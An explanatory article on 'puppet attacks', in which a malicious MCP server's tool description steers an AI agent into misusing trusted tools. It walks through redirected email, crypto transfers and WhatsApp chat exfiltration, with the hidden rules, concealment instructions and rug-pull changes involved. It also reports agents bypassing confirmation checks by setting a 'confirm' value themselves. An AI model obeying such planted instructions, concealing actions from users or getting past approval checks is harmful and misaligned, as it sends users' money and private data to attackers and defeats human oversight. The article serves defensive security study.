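# Puppet attacks: malicious tools that steer an AI agent into misusing trusted ones

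## How one tool's text can control another tool

In a puppet attack, one tool makes an AI agent misuse another. The user has connected several tools to the agent, including one from an attacker. The agent learns what each tool does from its description, and the description of the attacker's tool contains a false rule about a different tool, for instance that all email has to go to a certain address. The next time the user asks the agent to send an email, it follows the rule and uses a trusted email tool to send the message to the attacker, even if the attacker's tool never runs.

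In this field, an agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools. The model can only produce text, so it needs an application, called the host, to act on that text. The host passes the user's words to the model, runs the connections to outside tools and asks the user for approval. Claude Desktop and the code editor Cursor are both hosts. The tools come from servers, which are programs that each offer one or more tools. These servers usually run on the user's own computer rather than a distant machine, as the software developer Simon Willison (2025) points out in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*.

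Hosts and servers from different makers work together because they follow a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The main developer kits get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the announcement of the July 2026 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

### One harmless request

Suppose a user has connected a single server with a single tool, which sends email.

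Before the user types anything, the host asks the server for a list of its tools. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), each entry has a name, a plain-language description and an input schema, which formally defines the arguments (input values) the tool takes. The specification's example is a weather tool with a one-line description and one argument, a location. The email tool would take a recipient, a subject and a body. Older papers call this stage registration because connections then began with a handshake in which the server declared its capabilities. The July 2026 revision removed the handshake, and a host can now keep a copy of the tool list and reuse it. The attack relies on the text being in place before the user's request, which is true with or without the handshake.

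Next, the host puts the tool descriptions from all the user's servers into the model's context, the text that the model reads before it produces output. The architecture overview from Model Context Protocol (2026) leaves each application to decide how to handle that context. According to *MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the descriptions usually become part of the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation.

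Suppose the user asks the agent to send the minutes of a meeting to Anna and gives her address. The model reads the request along with everything already in its context, picks the email tool and fills in the arguments. MCP calls this "model-controlled" because the model, not program code, connects the request to the tool, based on what it has read. The host sends the model's choice to the server as a formal message called a tool call. It may ask the user to confirm first, which the specification recommends but does not require. The server checks the arguments and sends the email from the account the user linked at installation. It then returns a short result, which the host adds to the model's context, and the model tells the user that the email has been sent.

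*Beyond the Protocol* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2025) splits the same route into nine steps for a request to transfer cryptocurrency. The steps include the initial download of the server's software and the server's own call to an outside service, such as a wallet.

Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host keeps the full conversation and gives each server only the information it needs. The email server therefore receives an address but not the user's sentence about Anna.

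### A second server

Invariant Labs, a company that builds security software for agents, describes one such attack in its *MCP Security Notification* (2025). Invariant connected Cursor to a trusted server with an email tool and to a malicious server with a tool for adding two numbers. Below the line about addition, the malicious tool's description included a false claim that the tool had a side effect on the email tool, so that all mail now had to go to one fixed address for an invented technical reason. It also included an instruction not to bother the user with this. When the user asked the agent to email someone else, the agent sent the email to the attacker. Invariant gives no count of trials, so the experiment shows that the attack could work in one popular host in the spring of 2025, but not how often.

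Nothing in this sequence breaks the protocol. The malicious server answers the request for its tool list with a well-formed list. The tool description is free text, and *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, points out that the protocol does not validate it. The host puts both servers' descriptions into the context, as it should. When the user asks for an email, the context contains an email tool, the address the user gave and the malicious server's rule about addresses. The model then writes a call that names the right tool and has a valid address in the recipient field. The email server has no reason to reject the call, so it sends the message with the user's account and permissions.

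No one asked the agent to add numbers, so the adding tool never ran, and its code could be entirely harmless. The session log lists only the trusted email tool, so a user who checks it for unfamiliar tools won't notice the attack. The only trace is the address in the email call's arguments.

The attacker needs little access. In the threat model of Li and colleagues, the attacker can look up which tools a benign server offers and publish a malicious server on a public marketplace, but cannot see the user's requests or the inside of the language model. The adding server follows MCP's design principle that a server should not be able to "see into" other servers, since it only supplies text. This isolation helps the attacker slightly, because the email server handles the wrong address but has no copy of the user's request to check it against. Granting permissions server by server doesn't prevent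 the attack either, because each server stays within its own permissions.

### Why the model follows the rule

This weakness is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where a language model will read it and the model treats the text as an instruction. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the text in material the model will process later, rather than entering it directly. Invariant Labs classifies malicious tool descriptions as a special case of indirect prompt injection.

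*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), discusses common countermeasures, such as training models to prioritise actual instructions over text in the data that looks like instructions. It argues that these countermeasures all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that inherently makes none.

Tool descriptions are an especially awkward case because they are meant to direct the model. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification advises the makers of a shopping-basket tool to state in its description how long a basket lasts, so that the model can take this into account. It also has the model carry the basket's number from one tool's result into the next tool's arguments. A model could hardly use tools if it ignored their descriptions, and filling a basket requires one tool's text to affect a call to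 another. Both basket tools come from the same server, however, whereas the adding tool exploits the lack of any limit on whose tools a description may govern. Shen and colleagues likewise attribute the problem to MCP not isolating servers from each other by default, which means an instruction from one can stay in the context and take effect when the user calls on another.

### What counts as a puppet attack

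The term "puppet attack" comes from Song and colleagues, who define it as an attack on a user with several servers installed, in which a malicious server uses its tool description to influence the agent's planning so that the agent takes unauthorised actions through benign tools. In this strict sense, the malicious tool contributes only text, and the harm is done through the trusted tool. Their longer account also includes a variant in which the agent secretly calls the malicious tool whenever the user calls the trusted one, so the malicious tool's calls appear in the log.

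Ordinary malicious software does harm through its code, whereas this attack works through the tool's text. Willison gives an example of harmful code, a tool whose function sends whatever it receives to an outside address. Someone can stop that tool by reading its code or blocking its network access, but neither measure affects the adding tool's rule about email.

Some poisoned descriptions work only if the agent runs the attacker's tool. An earlier experiment by Invariant Labs also used an adding tool, whose description told the model to read private files, including login keys, and pass their contents to the tool as an extra argument. The files reach the attacker only when the agent calls the adding tool, so a user who never uses it is safe from that route, and a monitor on the tool's calls could detect the attack. Li and colleagues call this explicit tool poisoning. Invariant uses "tool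 poisoning" for all attacks through tool descriptions, a class that includes puppet attacks.

Malicious instructions can also arrive in a web page or a tool's result, even when no installed server is malicious. In Willison's hypothetical example, a stranger sends the user a WhatsApp message containing an instruction to forward the user's other messages. The agent reads that text only after a tool fetches it, whereas a tool's description is in the context from the start. Attackers do not seem able to use the two positions interchangeably. Li and colleagues, citing earlier tests, report that most existing injection methods become much less effective when the text is moved from a tool's result to its description.

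Puppet attacks go by other names, whose definitions differ slightly. Invariant used "shadowing" for what happened to the email tool. Willison quotes the writer Elena Cross on "cross-server tool shadowing", in which a malicious server overrides or intercepts calls to a trusted one. Interception suggests that the call ends up with the attacker's server, which a puppet attack does not need. Shen and colleagues use the same phrase for instructions planted in tool descriptions or responses, although the summary table in their catalogue describes the entry as a conflict of names. *MCP-DPT* (2026), another catalogue of attacks, reserves "tool shadowing" for a tool whose name and description mimic a trusted one. The "Puppet Server" attacks in *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026), a framework for testing MCP servers, are broader still, since the malicious server may also return hostile content or take actions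 that steer the agent.

Li and colleagues' term, "implicit tool poisoning", is the narrowest. They require that the poisoned tool never run, and they formally define the attacker's goal as making the agent call a *different* trusted tool from the one the request would normally trigger. In their example, the user asks to read a file and the agent instead uses the file-writing tool to alter a login key. Read literally, this definition excludes the redirected email, where the agent calls the tool the user wanted and only the address is wrong. That form is called parameter tampering, and it is probably harder for a user to notice because the expected tool runs at the expected moment. Because the definitions differ, success rates from different papers can measure different things.

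### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for this kind of failure long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler had permission to write files in its home directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

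Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its licence to write to its home directory, but could not specify which one it meant to use for each file. He rejects the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write to the billing file, for example, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever another appeared. He instead proposes using a capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The user passes the compiler this token instead of a file name, and a user with no right to write to the billing file has no token for it.

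An agent with an email account is in much the same position as the compiler, with the parts handed out differently. At Tymshare the user supplied the damaging name and the compiler's licence supplied the power. In a puppet attack the power comes from the user, who has linked the account, and the damaging address comes from a third party's text. In both cases a plain string of characters decides where the output goes, and the string carries no record of who chose it. (MCP writers also use "confused deputy" for a separate flaw, in which a login proxy lets an attacker exploit consent that the user gave earlier.)

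The comparison has a limit, which the NCSC points to when it describes prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy's colleagues could change the operating system so that the compiler declared which authority it was using. A language model, however, takes in the user's request and the attacker's rule as one text and can misreport which of them an address came from, so the host would have to supply any dependable record of the source.

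## The redirected cryptocurrency transfer: the study that named the attack

Invariant's email experiment showed that one server's text could redirect another server's tool, but not how often this works. Song and colleagues, from four Chinese universities and the financial technology company Ant Group, named the puppet attack in June 2025 and measured how often it succeeded against five language models. They also studied the two steps that must come before any attack, a marketplace listing the malicious server and a user installing it.

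Their example is a cryptocurrency payment. Most of the financial servers they found in public collections handle cryptocurrency, and a payment sent to the wrong address may be lost for good.

### One transfer in nine steps

The user has installed a wallet server, which lets the agent send ETH, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. The user asks the agent to send 1 ETH to an address on Base, another blockchain network. The user has also installed a second server, which belongs to the attacker. Its tool description contains a rule that all transfers on the blockchain must go to a "privacy proxy" at a different address.

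Under this rule, the money goes to the attacker. The rule sounds reasonable because a real service of this kind would pass the money on, so that outsiders couldn't easily link the sender to the recipient.

Song and colleagues divide the route of a transfer into nine steps. With the attacker's server installed, they run as follows:

1. Initial configuration: the host fetches the servers' software and starts it.
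2. Registration: both servers supply their tool descriptions, and the attacker's rule comes in with them.
3. Task proposal: the user asks for the transfer and gives the recipient's address.
4. Prompt assembly: the host combines the request with the rest of the context, so the model now has two addresses in front of it.
5. Planning: the model picks the wallet's transfer tool and fills in the arguments. The tool and the amount are what the user wanted, but the address is the attacker's.
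6. Invocation: the host sends the call to the wallet server, which verifies it and runs the tool.
7. Outside service: the wallet service signs the transaction and submits it to the blockchain.
8. Return of results: the wallet server passes the outcome back to the model.
9. Summary: the model tells the user how the transfer went.

In the paper's analysis, the attack affects registration, prompt assembly and planning, and the harm occurs at invocation. After that, the transfer proceeds as usual. If the model's summary includes the address, an attentive user might notice that it is wrong, but by then the money has gone.

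The same analysis lists only registration and prompt assembly as affected by tool poisoning, so the puppet attack differs in affecting planning. That distinction is blurry, because in the authors' own poisoning example, a search tool's description tells the model to read a secret key first and pass it along with the search, which also changes the plan. The number of servers is a clearer difference. Tool poisoning needs only the malicious server, whereas a puppet attack also needs a trusted server with a tool worth misusing. The authors describe this as coordination between two servers, although the attacker controls only one of them and the wallet's developer has no part in the attack.

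The attacker therefore has to guess what else the user has installed. In the general account of the attack, the attacker first looks for a widely used trusted tool, then writes the malicious description to target it. The privacy-proxy rule requires less guesswork because it covers all transfers and would apply to any wallet server the user had.

Song and colleagues also use the nine steps to decide where a defence should go. They propose a security gateway, built into the host, that scans for malicious instructions at registration and again at prompt assembly. The gateway has to detect a malicious rule from its wording, and it would not check whether the address in the finished call matches the one the user typed.

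### The success rates

The researchers connected a widely used host to malicious servers they had built and ran it with five models from 2024 and early 2025. They tested puppet attacks, tool poisoning and a third type, malicious external resources, in which a harmless server fetches a web page or other outside material that contains the attacker's instructions. They left out rug pulls because these end in the same kind of malicious description as the other attacks.

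The table gives the share of trials in which each attack succeeded. The interval is calculated from the published puppet rates, assuming 30 trials per model.

| Model | Puppet attack | 95% interval for puppet attack | Tool poisoning | Malicious external resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% | 74–97% | 96.67% | 90% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.67% | 59–88% | 80% | 86.67% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70% | 52–83% | 86.67% | 93.33% |
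| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 23.33% | 12–41% | 10% | 53.33% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0–11% | 46.67% | 83.33% |
| Average | 52% | | 64% | 81.33% |

The paper gives two figures for the number of trials, so choosing one requires an assumption. Its introduction mentions 30 attempts for each attack type, but according to its description of the set-up, each attack was repeated ten times per model. Ten trials can only produce multiples of 10%, so they could not have produced the 76.67% success rate for Claude, which is 23 out of 30. All the other success rates for individual models also fit 30 trials. Perhaps the researchers ran three scenarios ten times each, which would explain both figures, but that is a guess.

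The table uses Wilson intervals, a standard way to estimate which underlying rates are compatible with a small count, even a count of zero. The order of the top three models means little, because Gemini's 90% and DeepSeek's 70% could easily come from equally vulnerable models. The gap between those three and the bottom two is much too large to be chance. The attack failed against GPT-4o 30 times in a row, but that is still compatible with an attack that works one time in ten.

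These intervals account only for random variation in a model's output between repeats of the same test. They don't cover the effects of rewording the description or changing the host, which could be larger than the effect of chance. It is also unclear whether the trials used the ETH transfer. For lack of space, Song and colleagues describe only a tool poisoning scenario in detail and refer readers to their code repository for the rest. If they tested the variant in which the agent secretly calls the malicious tool, the success rate would not measure how often a model changes the address in a payment.

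### Are puppet attacks harder than tool poisoning?

On average, the puppet attack succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 64% for tool poisoning. This doesn't necessarily mean that models resist instructions about someone else's tool better than instructions about the tool that contains them.

Most of the gap comes from GPT-4o. Without it, the averages are 65% for puppet attacks and 68% for tool poisoning, which is no real difference with this many trials. LLaMA fell for the puppet attack more often than for tool poisoning (seven of 30 trials versus three), though these counts are small.

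The attacks may also have involved different kinds of harm. In the paper's poisoning scenario, the user asks for the price of ETH, and the tool's description contains an instruction to report it 10% too low, supposedly to protect users from bad trades. A model might follow that instruction but refuse to send money to a stranger, or the reverse. The researchers would have had to keep the harmful action the same and change only the server to find out whether the source of the instruction matters.

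Song and colleagues also conclude from these results that models which are better at using tools tend to be more vulnerable. They note that Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek do well on a public ranking of tool use, and that attacks succeed most often against these three. This makes sense, because a model has to read descriptions closely and carry out several steps correctly to do what the attacker wants. But five models is a small sample, and they differ in many ways besides their skill with tools. GPT-4o fits the pattern badly, since it followed instructions from external resources in 83% of trials and the puppet instruction in none.

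### What counted as a refusal

The researchers also recorded a refusal rate, which they define as the share of attempts in which the model explicitly declines because it recognises malicious intent or possible harm. An attack can fail without a refusal, for example if the model ignores the false rule and pays the right person, or gets the tool call wrong.

Failures of this kind are common in the tool poisoning trials. LLaMA carried out the attack in 10% of them and refused in 13.33%, so about three-quarters ended in some other way. In the puppet trials, however, the success and refusal rates add up to 100% for all five models. Taken literally, this means that in all 150 trials the model either did what the attacker wanted or recognised the danger and declined, and never overlooked the attacker's rule or failed at the task.

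That is hard to believe, especially of LLaMA, which has a puppet refusal rate of 76.67%. The paper attributes LLaMA's low success rates mainly to its limited ability to use tools, not to any recognition of malicious actions. More likely, "refusal" in the puppet column means any trial in which the attack failed. Records of the individual trials would settle the question, and the team's public repository, MCP-Artifact, is meant to hold all the experimental data.

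Whether the model recognised the attack or just ignored the rule matters most for GPT-4o, which had a refusal rate of 100%. If it recognised the attack all 30 times, that ability might protect it against similar attacks. If it just followed the user's request and ignored the rule, a more persuasive rule might have worked. The difference also affects the user, because a refusal stops the payment, while a model that ignores the rule sends it as requested.

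The same problem affects the paper's overall figures. Song and colleagues report an average refusal rate of about 22% across the three attacks. The puppet attack results account for more than half of that, and the average for the other two attacks is just under 10%. So explicit refusals may have been even rarer than the 22% average suggests.

### Later tests

Other results suggest that GPT-4o's zero does not mean it is immune. The model followed malicious tool descriptions in nearly half of the poisoning trials, so it did not generally reject them. In April 2026, *MCP Pitfall Lab* reported that puppet attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 32.1% of 215 completed runs.

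That test used much more varied material, covering three kinds of work (email, documents and cryptocurrency) and twelve attack templates. Each template had a simple version and one that combined several steps or points of entry. A run counted as a success only if the record of tool calls linked the attacker's input to the harmful action. Against GPT-4o, the simple versions succeeded in 41.7% of runs and the combined ones in 22.4%, perhaps because an attack with more steps can fail at more points. Across four OpenAI models, the success rate was 34.5%.

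The two studies don't measure quite the same thing, though. *MCP Pitfall Lab* defines puppet attacks more broadly, and its trusted servers had deliberate weaknesses, such as no check on where data could go. So some of its successful attacks wouldn't count as puppet attacks under a strict definition. Still, the comparison shows how much a success rate for "puppet attacks on GPT-4o" depends on the test.

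In *MCPShield*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including the more recent Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, against ten malicious servers. They call the set MCP-Artifact, which is also the name of Song's repository. Without any added defence, seven of the ten servers succeeded against five of the models and six succeeded against DeepSeek, so the newer models were still vulnerable to most of the set. These results are close to the 66% average that Song and colleagues found across their three attacks, but Zhou and colleagues counted servers rather than trials, so the match may be a coincidence. They also don't separate the results by type of attack, so there is no puppet rate to compare.

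### Getting listed on a marketplace

The attack works only if the malicious server reaches a user's computer. Users mostly find servers through marketplaces, and Song and colleagues tried to get a suspicious one listed on Smithery, MCP.so and Glama. In June 2025, Smithery listed more than 7,000 servers, MCP.so more than 13,000 and Glama more than 5,000.

The team built a server with one tool, a weather forecast, which had a harmless name and description. The code contained a hidden function that stood in for malicious behaviour but did nothing. The documentation explained that the server simulated an attack and how it did so, so anyone who read it before approving the listing would have known.

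All three marketplaces accepted the server without a warning, and Glama labelled it "safe to use". The researchers removed it after the test. They also found that the marketplaces didn't host the server's code. A developer submits a name and the address of a project on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the listing links to that project. A check at submission therefore doesn't cover changes the developer makes to the code later.

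The test is indirect evidence about puppet attacks. The suspicious part was in the code, and the tool description was benign. A puppet server can have benign code and a malicious description, and the team did not submit one like that. One could also defend Glama's label, since the function really was harmless. The test does establish that in 2025 a server could get through with documentation that announced an attack, so it is doubtful that anyone at these marketplaces was reading tool descriptions very carefully.

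### Would users notice?

For the next stage, the researchers built a mock marketplace and recruited 20 people through universities, research institutes and personal recommendations. Most were researchers, developers or students, six listed security as part of their role, and 18 were already somewhat familiar with MCP. The marketplace offered 13 servers, according to the study's description, and four of them were malicious, one for each attack type in the paper.

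The participants first had to choose servers for an agent that plans trips, without knowing that any were malicious. They picked about three each, and 15 of the 20 picked at least one malicious server. Four of the 13 servers were malicious, so someone who picked three at random would get at least one of them 71% of the time. The participants therefore neither favored nor avoided the malicious servers, and one explained that they paid more attention to what the servers did. The participants also knew that the marketplace was a simulation, which may have made them less careful than they would be with their own computers.

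The researchers then revealed that four servers were malicious and asked the participants to find them. One person found all four and eight found none. Participants found 1.15 on average, while someone marking four at random would find 1.23 on average. The published results don't list wrong accusations, so it isn't clear how many servers each person marked, but the group showed little sign of being able to tell the malicious servers from the others. The six people with a security role did better, finding 2.2 on average compared with 0.7 for the other 14, although one of the six found none.

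Fourteen of the participants examined the source code, mainly for file operations, outside connections and signs of concealment. A puppet server needs none of these, which may explain why puppet attacks are hard to find.

In the last task, the researchers named the four malicious servers and asked how each attack worked. No one explained all four correctly. Of the 12 people who had found at least one server earlier, five correctly explained the tool poisoning and puppet attacks, three explained the attack through external resources, and one explained the rug pull.

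Three participants had asked a language model to examine the code. The model pointed out suspicious functions in the tool poisoning and external-resource servers, but it did not help with the puppet server. One of the three, a researcher and developer, said that language models miss these attacks by "misinterpreting malicious prompts as legitimate tool descriptions". This is one person's experience with the models of early 2025, and a reviewer model told to look for such rules might do better. But the explanation is plausible, because the reviewer has the same difficulty as the agent in telling a false rule from an ordinary description.

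### The approval prompt

If the malicious rule gets past the marketplace, the user and the model, the user may still be able to stop the transfer when the host asks for approval, if it does. If the approval prompt shows the arguments, they will include the attacker's address. The user would have to compare it with the intended one, and an Ethereum address has 40 seemingly random characters after a short prefix.

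In interviews after the tasks, nine of the 20 participants admitted that they stop examining warnings, permission requests and the details of operations after the first few uses. Five had got into the habit of turning on automatic approval for everything, a setting that hosts such as Cursor offer. Song and colleagues attribute this to fatigue, since an agent with a complicated task may call dozens of tools within minutes.

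Sixteen participants thought marketplaces should act as security gatekeepers, and at least 14 said star ratings, verification badges and similar assurances make them more trusting. Glama had put an assurance of this kind on the test server.

This fatigue also affected the participant who found all four malicious servers, a developer with a security role and more than five years' experience. In an interview, this participant said they would check the first couple of requests and then "just approve everything by default".

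## The WhatsApp demonstration: a harmless tool that changes after approval

A user can stop a malicious server when installing it or whenever the host asks for approval to run a tool. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack that got past both checks. The malicious server offered a harmless tool until the user had approved it, then changed the tool's description. During the attack, the approval dialog named only the WhatsApp tool, which the user trusted.

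The company had published its email experiment six days earlier. The malicious description in that experiment never changes, so it is easier to see what a user could have noticed.

### What the email user could see

In the adding tool's description, Invariant Labs justified the false rule about email with a made-up explanation that the system would find the real recipient in the body of the message. They also warned that the application would crash if the agent filled in the recipient field as usual.

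A user who read the whole description before approving the server could have found the rule. But according to Invariant, hosts typically showed users a simplified version and gave the model the full text.

It is less clear whether the user could see the attacker's address before approving the email, since it appeared only in the call's arguments. Invariant published a screenshot of Cursor's dialog for its other experiment, in which the adding tool collected the user's login keys. The dialog showed a short summary, and even its expanded view left out the key the agent was about to hand over. An email address is much shorter than a key, so the address may have been visible.

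### The fact-of-the-day tool

In the WhatsApp attack, the user has connected Cursor to a trusted server that lets the agent search contacts and read and send messages. The user then adds a second server, whose only tool returns a "fact of the day".

The second server belongs to the attacker. The first time it runs, its tool has a one-line description about random facts. From the second launch on, the description has a rule that every WhatsApp message must go to a certain phone number, which supposedly belongs to a proxy that passes messages on. The agent must also include the user's recent chats, supposedly so that the proxy can verify the user's identity. The description also includes an instruction not to mention any of this.

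| Step | What happened | What the user could see |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the new server | The server supplied the harmless description | The harmless description, if the host showed descriptions at all |
| Second launch | The server supplied the malicious description | Nothing, because the host gave no notice of the change |
| Asking for a message | The model read the request together with the false rule | Only the conversation |
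| Approving the WhatsApp call | The agent entered the attacker's number as the recipient and added the user's chats to the message | The name of the trusted tool, a phone number and the word "Hi" |

The dialog showed the recipient only as a phone number, which people who choose a recipient by name often don't know. The message contained the chats on the same line as "Hi", after enough blank space to push them off the screen. Cursor hid the scrollbar, so a user had no sign that there was more to read.

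Once the user approved the call, the trusted server sent everything to the attacker from the user's own account. WhatsApp's encryption didn't prevent this, because it protects a message on its way to the recipient, and the attacker was the recipient. The fact tool never had to run, which makes this a puppet attack in the strict sense. It also means that running the malicious server in a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach, would not have helped.

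Invariant Labs writes that the attack can take the user's "entire" chat history, but only if that history is in the model's context. The agent copies what it fetched earlier in the conversation, so a user who had only sent messages would lose much less. As with the email experiment, Invariant shows the attack working in Cursor but does not say how many trials it ran.

Invariant also tried the attack without a malicious server. A stranger sent the user a WhatsApp message containing a similar rule, which the agent read when it listed the user's chats. The agent then leaked the user's contacts. This attack was harder to achieve, and the text from the first experiment didn't work until Invariant adapted it. Invariant suggests one possible reason is that models give tool descriptions more authority than tool results. Li and colleagues found the reverse problem: attacks written for tool results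 were much less effective in tool descriptions. The two findings could both be true if malicious text works best in the position it was written for.

### The rug pull

Invariant calls this kind of change a rug pull, a term that also covers changes to a server's code. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for protecting tool definitions, gives the example of a wallpaper tool that keeps its name and version number but starts searching the user's documents for financial information and uploading them. That tool does the harm itself, whereas a rug pull leads to a puppet attack only when the new text steers the agent towards someone else's tool.

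Changing the description later helps the attacker because anyone who checks the server before then, whether a marketplace, a security scanner or the user, sees only the harmless version. The change doesn't make the model more likely to obey the new description.

Song and colleagues point out that MCP does not prohibit a server from changing its descriptions after registration. This allows developers to add tools and improve their descriptions. The documentation for one of MCP's developer kits includes an example in which a tool that runs a weekly report is updated while the server is running. It gets a new description and now also emails the report. That may be useful, but a user who approved a reporting tool has not agreed to let it send email.

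When the description changes, the kit automatically notifies the host that the tool list has changed. It sends the same notice when a developer adds or disables a tool, so the host has to fetch the list again and compare it with the old one to find out what changed. Under the July 2026 revision, hosts receive these notices only if they subscribe, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). The revision also requires servers to state how long a host can treat its copy of the list as fresh.

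These notices help honest developers keep hosts up to date, but they do little against an attacker. The specification only recommends sending them, so a malicious server can omit them. Invariant's server didn't need one anyway, because it switched descriptions at launch, when the host routinely fetches the tool list. A host that ignores the notices isn't protected either. In a feature request on Cursor's forum, a user complains that the command-line version of Cursor keeps its old tool list until the session restarts, but the new description would still load at the restart.

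Local servers usually come as packages from public collections, which makes silent changes easy. Invariant compares this to the problem on the Python Package Index, where attackers can upload a package and later add harmful code. If the host's settings don't specify a version, the host may download the newest one at the next launch, and the user gets the attacker's update without doing anything.

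Specifying a version would not have stopped the WhatsApp attack, though, because Invariant's server had both descriptions in its code from the start. Someone who read that code could have found the malicious one. With a remote server, the code runs on the attacker's machine, where the user can't inspect it and the attacker can change the description at any time. Invariant notes that an attacker could also show the malicious version only briefly or only to certain users, which would make the attack hard to trace.

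### Do hosts ask for approval again?

Invariant found in April 2025 that some hosts showed users a tool's description at first but didn't tell them when it later changed. According to *ETDI*, a change doesn't trigger a new approval prompt because hosts often tie approval to the tool's name or the current session, and don't check whether the rest of the tool's definition is still the same.

This does not seem to have improved much. In March 2026, Shen and colleagues wrote that current MCP clients still do not alert users when a tool's definition changes. This describes hosts in general, and individual ones may do better. The Model Context Protocol doesn't require such alerts. Its working draft on tools recommends that hosts show which tools the model can use, but it has no rule about asking users to approve a tool again after its description changes.

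Willison considers this part of the problem preventable. He thinks hosts should show users the original descriptions and alert them to any change. A host could detect changes by pinning each description, which means storing a fingerprint of the approved text and checking later versions against it. The user would still have to judge whether the new text is harmless.

### Servers that turn after several calls

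Invariant's server changed on its second launch, but other servers could change after the agent has used them for a while. *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) tested servers that return genuine results for a certain number of calls and manipulated ones after that.

Each agent worked with a single server on tasks that took several calls, in finance, navigation, web browsing or code repository management. The test has 360 tasks, ten for each combination of these four fields and nine kinds of attack. The researchers ran it with six models: GPT-5, GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.5 Flash. They counted only runs in which the agent received a manipulated result. An attack succeeded if the agent's final answer adopted the false information. Attacks succeeded in 69.5% of these runs, ranging from 60.2% for GPT-5 to 74.1% for GPT-4.1.

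These are not puppet attacks in the strict sense. There is no second server to misuse, and the malicious server's tool descriptions never change. In seven of the nine kinds of attack, the server withholds or falsifies its own data, for example by returning an empty list or reporting that an available product is out of stock. In one especially successful version, the server returned real data about the wrong thing, such as a different company's shares, and the agents accepted it in 90.6% of runs.

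The other two kinds come closer, because the server uses its results to make the agent do something outside the server's own job, such as reading login keys on the user's computer. Most of these attempts failed. Attempts to get such secrets all at once succeeded in 5% to 11% of runs, depending on the model. For attempts to collect them in small pieces over many calls, the success rate ranged from zero for GPT-5 to 54.8% for Claude Opus 4.8.

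Rostamzadeh and colleagues attribute the failed attacks to training that teaches models to resist instructions in tool results. The WhatsApp attack worked through a tool description, and models may be less wary of descriptions because they are supposed to follow them. The low success rates therefore don't mean that these models would have resisted the WhatsApp attack. The tasks also only involved looking things up, so the test doesn't show how often an agent would send a message or make a payment for the attacker.

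The researchers conclude that the honest phase makes the agent easier to manipulate, because a model would refuse the same manipulation much more readily on the first call. But they report no runs in which the server attacked from the first call, so the 69.5% has no baseline. An agent with only one source for a share price would probably believe a false price on the first call too. In the WhatsApp attack, the harmless phase served instead to get the user's approval. The model never used the fact tool, so the attack didn't depend on the model learning to trust it.

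This difference also matters for defence. The researchers built a monitor called SHIELD, which learns what a server's results normally look like during the honest phase and blocks later results that don't fit. It reduced the success rate to 42.7%, with an average false-alarm rate of 7.7%. In the WhatsApp attack, SHIELD would have had no results from the malicious server to examine.

### What can an approval dialog catch?

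Many hosts don't show a dialog at all. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, used AI coding agents to trace how 41 popular open-source hosts and developer kits handle an ordinary tool call. By default, 32 of them run the call without asking for approval, including 16 of the 25 finished applications. Seven applications, including the code editor VS Code, ask the user first. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, found a similar share, with 37.2% of the applications in their sample making each call wait for the user's decision.

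Cursor and Claude Desktop are not open source, so Yao and colleagues relied on documentation for these and five other closed-source products. Including all seven lowers the share of unapproved calls by about as much as expected if they all prompt the user for approval by default. This agrees with what Invariant reported in 2025 about Cursor and Claude Desktop.

The trusted server seldom asks for confirmation itself. Yao and colleagues studied tools whose effects are hard to undo, such as those that send messages or move money. They estimate that 90% of such tools in MCP's official registry come from servers that don't check with anyone before acting. Most of the others have a check that the model can pass on its own, for instance by setting a "confirm" value in the call. In an experiment with a server of this kind, an attacker's text told agents to delete a note but didn't mention the "confirm"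 value. The models tried to delete the note 169 times, and in 127 of those attempts they succeeded by setting the value themselves.

Users can also turn the dialog off without realising how much they are approving. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) points out that "Always Allow" applies to a tool regardless of its arguments. Someone who picks this option for WhatsApp's sending tool has approved every future recipient, including an attacker. An unfamiliar tool would still trigger a prompt, but a puppet attack uses the tool that already has permission.

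If a dialog does appear, the tool's name is sometimes enough to expose the attack. A user who has asked for a summary of a file should be suspicious of a dialog for sending a WhatsApp message. In Invariant's demonstration, however, the user had asked to send a message, so the tool was expected and only its arguments could reveal the attack.

The hidden chats are the easier of the two problems to fix. The host can wrap long lines and keep the scrollbar visible, as Willison urges. A user who sees a long list of private chats after "Hi" will probably cancel. MCP's working draft recommends showing a tool's inputs before the call so that users can prevent data theft, but this does little if most of the input is off the screen, as it is in Cursor's dialog.

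The dialog already showed the recipient's whole phone number, so a better layout would not help users notice a wrong one. Users think of the recipient by name but have to recognise the number. The host could look the number up in the user's contacts and display the name, or warn that there is no match. Ordinary program code would have to do this, because a model misled by the story about the proxy might describe the number as correct. This check would still miss a wrong recipient who is in the user's contacts.

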